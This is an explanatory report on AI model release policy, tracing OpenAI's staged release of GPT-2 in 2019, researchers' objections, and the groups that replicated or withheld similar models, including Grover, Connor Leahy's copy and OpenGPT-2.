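# Does Withholding an AI Model Provoke Others to Replicate It?

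## What does it mean to withhold a model, and why is openness the norm?

Withholding an AI model means declining to release an existing model, or keeping back what others would need to rebuild it. The practice became a public controversy in February 2019, when the American laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI published only a small version because members of the lab feared that people would use the full one to flood the internet with fake articles. Developers have since held back other models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Outsiders have often objected, and some have built similar models themselves and put them online for anyone to use.

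A copy of a withheld model may be a reaction to the refusal to release it, or it may equally have been in development already. Judging which requires some knowledge of what a model consists of and what researchers normally expect from one another.

### What a replicator has to supply

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the connection strengths when the output is wrong. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, explains that researchers share a model by uploading the weights and a file of code that defines the network's structure. Anyone who has both can run the model or retrain it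 to behave differently, including by removing its safeguards.

Making the weights takes code, data, computing power and people who know how to combine them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from text, images or audio, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further, often with people rating its answers.

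A research paper covers these ingredients unevenly. Papers at the main conferences run to about eight pages and explain what the researchers changed, why it works and how the model scored. Authors commonly post their training code as well. The data is usually already public, with exceptions such as JFT-300M, a collection of labelled images that Google's researchers use but do not share. Computing power is the one ingredient that no paper can pass on. This hardly matters for a small model, because others can rerun the code and get something very similar. For a large one, rerunning the code may take many weeks and cost thousands of dollars or far more. In such cases, Shevlane writes, colleagues generally expect the authors to upload the weights. With the weights, others can use the model without paying to train it again.

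Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists what makes replication easier: a technical account of the training process, the training code, configuration settings such as the batch size (how many examples the model processes at once), and logs of how the error fell during training. Even with all of this, a replicator cannot reproduce the model exactly without the original training data. In practice, replication therefore means building a model of similar ability, which is easier, and a published description can help a great deal. Independent researchers built OpenGPT2, an early copy of GPT-2, from OpenAI's technical reports alone, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). When a developer publishes its method but keeps its weights, a replicator mainly lacks data and money.

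The cost of a training run protects the developer while few others can afford it, an advantage known in the field as a compute moat. The parity lag, the time between a closed model's appearance and that of an open-weight model of similar ability, roughly indicates how much protection developers get in general. Bengio and colleagues, using data from 2025, put it at about a year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months as of September 2026. Both figures draw on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. They compare only ability and don't show whether the makers of the open model were copying anybody.

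A leak spares the copier all this work because it releases the original weights. In 2022 someone leaked the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 12 days after its maker, Stability AI, first offered the model as a hosted service. We can learn something about security from that leak, but little about whether withholding a model moves others to build one. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a less clear case. It can make parts of the training far cheaper, but only if the developer can query the stronger model or obtain its outputs. A company that sells access to its model therefore gives would-be copiers some help that a company offering no access does not.

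### From silence to full release

Release is a matter of degree. Solaiman arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table below follows that gradient with some adjustments, mainly a separate row for silence.

| Choice | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, not even the knowledge that the model exists | GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and announced in March 2023 |
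| Announcement without release | A paper or a demonstration | Gopher, a language model from the Google sister company DeepMind |
| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions first and larger ones later, while the developer watches for misuse | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Structured access | Use of the model through a controlled interface, without the weights | GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an interface in 2020 |
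| Open weights | Weights to download, run and alter | OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 |
| Full release | Weights, training data and code | BLOOM, from BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers |

Most leading models now reach the public through structured access. With GPT-3, OpenAI wrote rules for users, such as a ban on targeted political messaging, and monitored use so that it could step in. None of that is possible once the weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can then copy, modify and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight. Probably the best general argument for withholding is that a developer can still release the weights later, but cannot take them back once they are out. Replication weakens this argument, because the option to wait is worth very little once somebody else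 publishes an equivalent model.

People in the field use the word "open" loosely. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, and calls models like Alibaba's Qwen "open-weight". Most releases called "open" are open-weight. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. So even a prominent open release may withhold much of what a replicator would want.

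Solaiman's timeline of publicly known systems from 2018 to 2022 shows mostly open releases until GPT-2 and more closed and limited ones afterwards, though models with fewer than six billion parameters still tended to be more open. The timeline necessarily leaves out models whose developers kept quiet about them. Those models would make a useful comparison, because people could not have objected to a refusal they did not know about.

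### Why researchers expect release

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers make public, when, and to whom. In machine learning, authors are expected to release their software promptly with the paper. Much of this expectation comes from ordinary scientific needs. Other researchers need to be able to check the result. Shevlane compares the training code to a biologist's lab notebook and remarks that the best description of a model is the model itself. With the weights, a sceptic can test whether the model performs as the authors say. Other researchers also want to build on the result, since papers are short and narrow and each one adds to work that others began.

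Openness also earns researchers credit. Job advertisements ask for first-author papers at the big conferences, company laboratories sometimes consider publications when deciding promotions, and reviewers favour papers that link to their code. NeurIPS, the most prestigious of these conferences, asks authors to submit code where a main result depends on an experiment. A researcher who withholds work therefore gives up some of this credit, as well as letting colleagues down.

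Researchers who publish a conference paper gain recognition but no ownership of its ideas. They can demand a citation, but the rules of the field do not let them stop a colleague from using the method. As Shevlane describes them, those rules gave no particular role to risks to society. Someone who rebuilds a withheld model from its paper is therefore acting within the field's rules, and may well feel that they are upholding them.

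Some of the reasons for openness are political. Solaiman counts the concentration of power among the most prominent arguments for access, because few organisations can build large models and closed systems let those few decide who may study them. Outsiders also doubt the stated motives for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has predicted that within a few years everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is unwise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) contrasts this with the observation by others in the industry that secrecy arrived at about the time the models became economically useful, when keeping them closed let their makers capture more of the value. A company could both believe that openness is unwise and profit from secrecy, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

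In practice, many papers fall well short of this norm. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) reports that, of 146 papers on AI for programming, 65 released code, 57 released data, only 15 released weights, and about half released nothing. The low figure for weights may partly reflect older, simpler models that others could easily retrain. But models of satellite imagery and similar data are harder to retrain, and *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) still finds that 39% of papers on them released no weights. Nineteen percent of all the papers released code without the model, so anyone who wanted to use the work would have to attempt the training again. Almost none of this causes a scandal. Researchers evidently tolerate a lot of unannounced non-release, so when an announced refusal offends them, they must be objecting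 to more than the missing files.

Their stated opinions are mixed too. In a 2019 survey of 524 authors from the leading conferences, a strong majority thought that research institutions should review work for potential harms before publishing it. The closest recent survey asked a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The survey deliberately left the term undefined, so some may have been thinking of weights and others of data and code, while others may just have been responding to the term's good reputation.

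The respondents were about 4% of the people invited, and 77% of them worked in universities or research organisations, which have the most to gain when companies publish. Two thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. When asked for their single greatest worry, respondents named malicious use most often, but only 11% did so. A researcher can hold all of these views without contradiction until a model is both impressive and easy to misuse. The survey does not show which view respondents would compromise on in that case.

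### What others can do about a withheld model

Faced with an announced refusal, other researchers and companies have roughly these options, and a single group may take several of them in turn:

- Criticise the decision in public, which costs little and may change the developer's mind.
- Replicate the model and publish the copy, so that the original restriction loses most of its force.
- Replicate the model and hold the copy back, either out of agreement with the developer or because the copy has commercial value.
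- Follow the example, and withhold their own models of the same kind.
- Ignore the matter and carry on with what they were doing.

According to Shevlane, a few research groups followed OpenAI's lead after GPT-2 and withheld similar models, while others released theirs. So one refusal can produce opposite responses. Cases where others ignore the refusal are easy to undercount, since few people write about a withheld model that nobody copied. A collection of famous cases will therefore make strong reactions look more common than they are.

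An effort to replicate or open up a model is a counter-reaction only if withholding the model caused the effort or made it happen sooner. Some replications don't qualify, because a team may rebuild a model out of interest or to make money, without considering the original developer's release policy.

People who say that withholding a model backfires may mean that it fails because a similar model becomes public anyway, that it speeds up copying, or that it creates a movement for openness that outlasts the dispute over one model. Withholding could easily fail without speeding up copying, if rivals were already at work. The claim about speed is best tested against how quickly others would have moved if the developer had said nothing, or had refused in a way that bothered fewer people. Releasing the weights is not a useful baseline, because everyone would have had them the same day, sooner than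 anyone could replicate the model. The question is therefore whether, when a developer shows the world a model and withholds it, others build and publish one that they would otherwise have built later or not at all.

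## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and why did researchers object?

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, over ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using eight million web pages. Such a model can also write. A user supplies an opening, the model predicts what is likely to come next, and the program adds a word and repeats the step.

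OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In one sample from the post, GPT-2 was given an opening about scientists discovering a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It continued the text as a news report and invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Text this coherent was new, but the model was far from reliable. The post lists repetition, sudden changes of topic and fires that burn under water among its failures. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable. On technical subjects the results could be poor.

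OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. So it released only the smallest of the model's four versions, along with a paper and code for generating text with it, and withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset. But the published code also defined the structure of the network, which gave a starting point to anyone who wanted to train a copy.

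OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model, so the researchers who protested in February were objecting to what looked like an open-ended refusal.

| Date (2019) | Parameters, corrected | Parameters, as first reported | What came with the model |
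|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Large samples of text from all four sizes, including the unreleased ones |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | Technical report, model contract for sharing with other organisations |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

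OpenAI at first miscounted GPT-2's parameters and corrected the numbers later in 2019, so the literature lists the smallest model at either 117 or 124 million parameters and the next smallest at either 345 or 355 million.

### The reasoning inside OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from a dissertation by Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral student at Oxford. Between 2019 and 2021 he conducted 42 interviews with 37 people, some at OpenAI and others researchers who had reacted to the decision. He also collected thousands of tweets. He found many interviewees by emailing conference authors in bulk. Most never replied, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in risk or in publication. Some treated him almost as a journalist and became defensive. He had also argued in print that publishing AI research can aid misuse, so he wasn't neutral. His study is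 very good evidence of what people said they were thinking, but it doesn't show how many others thought the same.

Concerns about publishing AI research predated GPT-2. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI staff and academics, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. In its charter, written soon afterwards, OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future. Meanwhile, staff were trying out GPT-2 as it improved. A senior member whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered colleagues telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and shared the results with colleagues, deliberately not picking out the best ones. He thinks this alarmed people a good deal more.

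The staff also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron expected careful release to be very important within about five years, and thought the field should start practising now, "when it will seem like a big joke". In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related network design, Transformer-XL, and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues assumed that Google would release such models in the ordinary way, and they were in a hurry to frame the discussion first. OpenAI evidently expected comparable models from elsewhere before it withheld GPT-2. Although this was only a guess about Google, it is a reason not to treat every later model of this kind as a reply to OpenAI.

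### A small advance or a new ability?

Many researchers thought GPT-2 was too ordinary to withhold. It had lowered the record perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 17.48, and one researcher joked on Twitter that this improvement of 0.8 must have made it dangerous. Another wrote in a blog post that the work was in the mainstream of the field, and asked what withholding it could achieve unless OpenAI had something that everyone else lacked.

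Shevlane grants that GPT-2's methods were not new, but he thinks the quality of its writing was. A small improvement in average prediction error can easily come with a large change in what readers will believe. He also thinks AI research is bound to look incremental. Credit for a paper goes mostly to its first and last authors, so researchers have little reason to join large, long projects, and breakthroughs accumulate over many small papers. If every developer publishes because its own step is small, nobody examines the steps together. The critics seem right that OpenAI could stay ahead only briefly, but that is little evidence that the model was harmless.

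The dispute illustrates what Shevlane calls the identification problem. A developer that wants to slow the spread of a capability has to name something its model can do that is both risky and not yet widely available. This skews which risks developers cite. GPT-2 could also have helped a government sort and search intercepted text, but BERT, a model that Google researchers had released in 2018, was about as good at this. Withholding GPT-2 for that reason would have achieved almost nothing, so OpenAI cited the risk of fake text instead.

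A developer can also focus on the wrong capability. OpenAI later used staged release for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, partly because it was concerned about surveillance. Outsiders then used CLIP to steer image generators. A member of OpenAI's policy team, called Robin in the dissertation, said the team had not given that use much attention.

Researchers also objected over credit. The new and powerful capabilities that make a model risky also make researchers famous, so OpenAI could hardly tell other researchers that GPT-2 was dangerous in a new way without seeming to announce a breakthrough. University researchers already complained that company laboratories marketed their papers better and received more than their fair share of citations, and many saw the warning as another example of this marketing.

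### Publicity, and who heard first

OpenAI was raising capital in 2019 and moving away from its non-profit form, so people readily concluded that the warning was an advertisement. Some researchers also wanted to protect the field's reputation. They feared that if the public came to expect too much of AI, the resulting disappointment would reduce funding, as it had in earlier "AI winters", and the rest of the field would suffer for the attention OpenAI was getting.

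OpenAI had made matters worse by briefing a handful of journalists in advance. Researchers complained that reporters had known about the work, and had even tried the model, before other scientists could. Some objected only to how OpenAI had handled the announcement. One wrote that OpenAI had been right not to release the larger model, but had explained itself in the wrong way and to the wrong audience.

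OpenAI replied that it meant the warning for people outside the field. It wanted governments to start monitoring how AI spreads and affects society, and readers to become more sceptical of text they find online. Robin told Shevlane that researchers were needed to settle how the field should publish, but were not clearly the right people to solve misuse as a whole. This explains why OpenAI spoke to journalists, but not why it went to them first. It could have let some scientists test the model that same week without putting any weights online. OpenAI could therefore have avoided at least some of the anger, and another developer might withhold a model just as firmly while causing less.

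OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. If Cameron's memory of the midterms is right, OpenAI was concerned several months before the publicity, which counts against the idea that it invented the concern for the launch. But he was recalling this a year or more later and had good reason to remember it that way. He also said the staff had expected a miserable reception.

### If copying is easy, why bother?

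An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. The training text came from the public web, so the main obstacle was money. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000, while researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated $250,000. A company could easily afford either. On this argument, the restriction would inconvenience honest researchers for a few weeks and then stop having any effect.

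OpenAI had claimed less than its critics supposed. It acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the results, and said that its strategy would limit how many might do so at first and give the field time to talk. It applied the same reasoning in May, when it released the 355-million-parameter model partly because it believed many others could already train one as good. OpenGPT-2, the first downloadable model roughly equal to the largest GPT-2, appeared in August, six months after the announcement. That was longer than the professor had estimated, but not very long.

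People who made this objection often added that somebody else would publish anyway. A doctoral student at a large Canadian laboratory told Shevlane that he expected his own work to be pretty harmful, but carried on because he was replaceable. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reject this reasoning because every researcher can use it, and then all of them publish work that most might have preferred to withhold. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good argument for having a norm, but it is less help to a single laboratory whose rivals have not adopted one.

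The Salesforce researchers thought restraint was pointless for a different reason. Training GPT-2 cost $250,000, but they estimated that adapting BERT to a reading comprehension test cost about $3. Since other people could change a model so cheaply after its release, they argued, efforts to govern it should not focus on its original makers. Robin agreed that changing a released model was cheap but concluded that governance should focus on the original makers. He argued that the high price of training gives the few who can afford it some influence over how people use the model, as long as they withhold the weights.

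The argument that withholding GPT-2 was futile is hard to reconcile with the claim that withholding provokes copying. Anyone who thought in February that a copy was only weeks away can't easily maintain that OpenAI's refusal to release the model caused it. But many people never bother to build things they could, and the announcement may have given some of them a reason to build a copy.

### Does publication help the defenders?

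Some critics thought the danger of such models was a reason to publish them. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which appeared on the website of the research group fast.ai one day after the announcement, made a case for release but did not say that OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, by contrast, responded to the common comparison with Photoshop, which had also made forgery easier, by arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

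Rowan Zellers was the lead author of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing the models, because researchers would then have no way to respond when an adversary built a better one. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that language models were not dangerous. When his own team later published one, called CTRL, he said that they were dangerous and that this made openness more important.

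Much of this reasoning came from computer security, as did OpenAI's term for its approach, "responsible disclosure". In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later, often after about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison fits AI.

They argue that a publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have discovered it themselves or got it elsewhere. It most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the discovery but not to make it. Who these people are depends on what the researchers publish. An original insight can help even very capable groups. Code matters more to weaker groups, since a strong one could write its own from the paper, and weights matter most to those who can't pay for training. The same conditions apply to defenders, but their benefit also depends on how many people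 start looking for a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and what it costs to get everybody to adopt it.

By this measure, the case for publishing is strong for software flaws. Someone else is likely to find the flaw anyway, and programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely and reaches users through automatic updates. The case is much weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because centrifuge plans don't help anyone build better defences, such as bunkers.

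Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often closer to the case of the locks. AI imitates people, so its misuse often exploits an ordinary social habit. They mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People identify one another by voice all the time, and no patch could end that habit without taking away something useful. Fake text also has no equivalent of the software maker, a single party who can receive the warning early and fix the problem for everybody.

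The closest equivalent to a software patch is a program that detects machine-written text. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods were in the low to mid-90s percent range. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. Forgers can also adapt by discarding the text that a detector catches. When the Grover team filtered its model's articles through its own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. The most important defenders may not need the model to be published, since companies like Facebook employ many AI researchers.

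Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would help misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They consider only the effects on security, leaving out the other benefits of openness, and they measure nothing. Their analysis is a strong argument against assuming that publication favours defence, but it does not establish that releasing GPT-2 in February would have favoured attackers.

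Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a text generator together with its detector was any safer than handing the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that nobody should do that with guns, and said that they should be given to researchers. But a developer can take a middle course and give researchers access to a model without releasing its weights to everyone. OpenAI offered some such access to four outside groups, on terms it set. Shevlane is sceptical of the argument that releasing a model helps people defend against its misuse, but he too thinks staged release would have worked better if more researchers had been able to study the model.

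### What OpenAI reported in August and November

The outside groups found that GPT-2 could deceive people. In Cornell University research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Readers later rated the credibility of three versions of the model out of ten, giving the full model 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and tested this with white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.

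Even so, by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, though it said it could not be aware of every threat. Withholding the full model only partly explains this lack of evidence, because a nearly equally convincing version and OpenGPT-2 had both been public since August. It seems more likely that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger, though a few months is a short time to judge. Cameron's argument about setting a precedent is less affected, because it never depended on GPT-2 itself doing much harm.

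In August, OpenAI reported that cooperation between laboratories was "difficult, but possible". The company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and no one had yet publicly released a full-size model. The conversations were awkward because they required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach. Two days after that report, the makers of OpenGPT-2 announced their model, and in September Salesforce published CTRL, which was slightly larger. OpenAI kept to its plan and released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case of a staged release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had contributed to the decision.

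## Who replicated GPT-2, and who chose to hold back?

Between May and September 2019, five groups announced language models at least as large as the full GPT-2. Three of these were publicly available to download before OpenAI released its own in November. Other groups trained similar models and kept them private, in some cases because OpenAI had withheld GPT-2.

The replicators could start from OpenAI's paper and code, but they still had to write the training code, collect the text and find the computing power. OpenAI did not name the groups that had told it of their replications by August, so some groups may have replicated the model without announcing it publicly.

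### Grover, a model built to write fake news

Grover came first, in late May. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, began work in April and finished in under two months. They used GPT-2's network design and trained models of 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters, matching three of OpenAI's four sizes. But they trained Grover only on news, and included each article's headline, date, authors and web domain along with the text. A user could therefore give Grover a headline and a newspaper to imitate and get a suitable article, whereas a GPT-2 user could steer the model only by writing an opening for it to continue.

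Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, report that the two smaller Grovers predicted news articles much better than GPT-2 models of the same size, though this may only be because GPT-2's training data included other kinds of text. They paid people to rate articles for trustworthiness. Articles from real propaganda sites scored 2.19 out of 3 on average, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news were less convincing than the originals.

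The team found that Grover was also good at detecting forgeries. After retraining as a detector, the largest Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detector of another kind. Smaller versions of Grover scored 71% to 80% against the largest one. This supports the team's argument that defenders need access to the strongest generators. It also means that a forger with a bigger model than the defenders' would have an advantage, whatever the team published.

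In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers shared the complaint that OpenAI had put journalists ahead of researchers, noting that people working on defences had at first seen a weaker version of GPT-2 than reporters had. OpenAI set strict terms for the four groups that later got access to the larger models. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. Partners needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

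Researchers could get the largest Grover by emailing Zellers, and by July he had shared it with more than 30 teams. He told Shevlane that he searched online for each applicant's name, and that a university address may have helped. Everyone else could download the training code, the smaller generators, and detectors of every size. The team had made the detectors by retraining nearly finished generators, and Shevlane wonders whether an attacker could reverse the process to recover the generators.

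Zellers thought the detectors gave enough protection, and Shevlane had the impression that Zellers would happily have published the largest model straight away. Zellers held it back because some colleagues considered such models dangerous and he thought a full release might "rub people the wrong way". So the Grover team followed OpenAI's example without sharing its assessment of the risk. They published the largest model in September because they thought that releasing it would do little harm now that other large models were public.

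Accounts differ on whether the Grover researchers consulted OpenAI. Shevlane writes that they did not contact OpenAI before their first release in May, while Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, say that the researchers discussed their findings with people there. Both could be true if those conversations took place after the release.

Grover was partly a response to GPT-2. In a footnote, the team credits OpenAI's staged release with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation, and Zellers says it partly inspired his decision to share the largest model with researchers. But OpenAI had both issued a warning and refused to release a model, and the warning could have interested the team in the problem even if the refusal had not annoyed them.

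### The student who changed his mind

In early June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in a blog post that he had replicated the full GPT-2. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy is the clearest example of someone who wanted to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it. He had once admired OpenAI, but he distrusted authority and assumed the company was acting out of greed, as "a big entity that's hoarding information". He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a magical, scary myth, which he expected to put off established researchers. But the mystique made him keener, because he thought of himself as a hacker, meaning a technically skilled person who is intrigued by what is off limits. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he said. His other main reason was that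 Google was giving him free computing power.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates he spent around 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. He had never worked with a transformer, the type of network GPT-2 uses, or with TPUs, Google's AI chips. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need", which left him to write the parts that read the data and train the model.

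Leahy got his computing from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that gives researchers free use of its chips, called TPUs. The first TPUs he received had too little memory for a model of this size, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask how he was finding the hardware. He replied that he was trying to build GPT-2 and would have needed a full "pod", a large group of TPUs that work together, and they offered him one. He estimates that the computing he used was worth about $43,000.

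The announcement attracted attention far beyond AI research, including a critical comment from a Spanish website about pregnancy. Leahy thought most people who responded favoured release. Zellers shared the post and argued that if even an undergraduate could reproduce GPT-2, that reflected badly on staged release.

Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's authors. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, mentioning the Russian disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the people at OpenAI friendly and took the dangers more seriously afterwards, but he still intended to publish.

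Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely and whose work Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris did not think that releasing the model would do much direct harm, since a better generator of "babbling text" was a small danger compared with the much more powerful systems of the future. He cared about the habits researchers would have by the time those systems existed, because laboratories might then need time to make a model safe and would be more likely to take it if the field was already used to delay. He saw the staged release of GPT-2 as a step in that direction.

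This argument convinced Leahy immediately. He thought GPT-2 had a small chance of becoming a case study in how the field sets its norms, and he did not want to be famous as the first person to break one. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he felt he had been part of the problem. He decided to keep the full-size model private.

By the time he announced this decision, Leahy also knew that his model was much worse than he had thought. Scores he obtained with OpenAI's help put its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles at 43.79, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2 (Leahy, 2019, *Addendum*). On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. He admitted to several "rookie mistakes" in his original evaluation, such as mixing the test text with the training text, and doubted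 that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2.

This makes Leahy's decision harder to interpret, because he gave up much less than he had expected. He argued that the model still had some value to others, who might save computing power by starting from it. He also believed that its faults were easy to fix but chose not to fix them, which counts in his favour. Still, nobody can know whether he would have withheld a model as good as GPT-2. When he first announced the project, he had already published his training code, instructions for collecting the data and two smaller models, the larger of which slightly exceeded the biggest version OpenAI had released at the time.

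Leahy later helped to found EleutherAI, which, according to VentureBeat, set out to build an open version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3.

### NVIDIA publishes the code for a larger model

NVIDIA, the leading maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most researchers train AI models, announced Megatron in August. It had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. A model this large doesn't fit easily on one machine, and NVIDIA's paper was mainly about how to divide the training among many GPUs. NVIDIA published the code for this but withheld the model's weights.

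This suited NVIDIA's business. Its head of research has said that part of his organisation tries to increase demand for the company's products by developing software that needs GPUs to run well. Robin, the member of OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that a company like NVIDIA wants to make it easy for customers to train large models on its chips, and has less to gain from publishing the weights.

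Megatron followed OpenAI's example by withholding the model, but its code made that example easier to disregard, because anyone with enough GPUs could now train something similar. Aaron Gokaslan, who was building his own copy of GPT-2 around this time, told Shevlane that a high school student could do it with the Megatron code and enough money.

### Two students publish a full-size copy

Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published OpenGPT-2 on 22 August. It had 1.5 billion parameters, like the full GPT-2, and anyone could download the weights. According to Shevlane, OpenGPT-2's perplexity scores were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest.

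Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI had not released its largest model, and that they wanted to give others one to build on and show how easy GPT-2 was to replicate. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, yet two students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced many of GPT-2's results, so many others could do the same. They cited Grover as evidence that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, and concluded that publishing their own model was a reasonable first step towards preventing abuse.

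Gokaslan and Cohen could do this partly because the Grover team had published its training code, which they adapted to GPT-2's method with hardly any changes to the training settings. Leahy had done most of his work before the code was available and had to guess many of the settings. Zellers thought that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and had probably missed some important settings. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so he did not fail for lack of computing power. All three were beginners, and Grover's code was probably a large part of the reason that Gokaslan and Cohen's copy worked and Leahy's failed. If so, the Grover team undermined OpenAI's plan more by publishing that code than it would have by releasing the largest model a few months early.

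The students also had to recreate OpenAI's training data. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, as OpenAI had, and removed duplicates and very short pages. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, and Gokaslan and Cohen wrote to the GPT-2 researchers several times for technical details but got no reply. The students did not tell OpenAI's policy team that they planned to publish.

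Limited access therefore motivated both Grover's release and OpenGPT-2. Zellers wanted people working on defences to be able to study the strongest models, while Gokaslan and Cohen wanted a full-size model that anybody could use, which a few more research partnerships would not have provided. OpenAI's failure to answer Gokaslan and Cohen's emails can't have provoked their project, because they were already working on it. But OpenAI missed a chance to talk to them before they published, as it had with Leahy. A conversation might not have changed anything, since Leahy still meant to publish after speaking to Clark.

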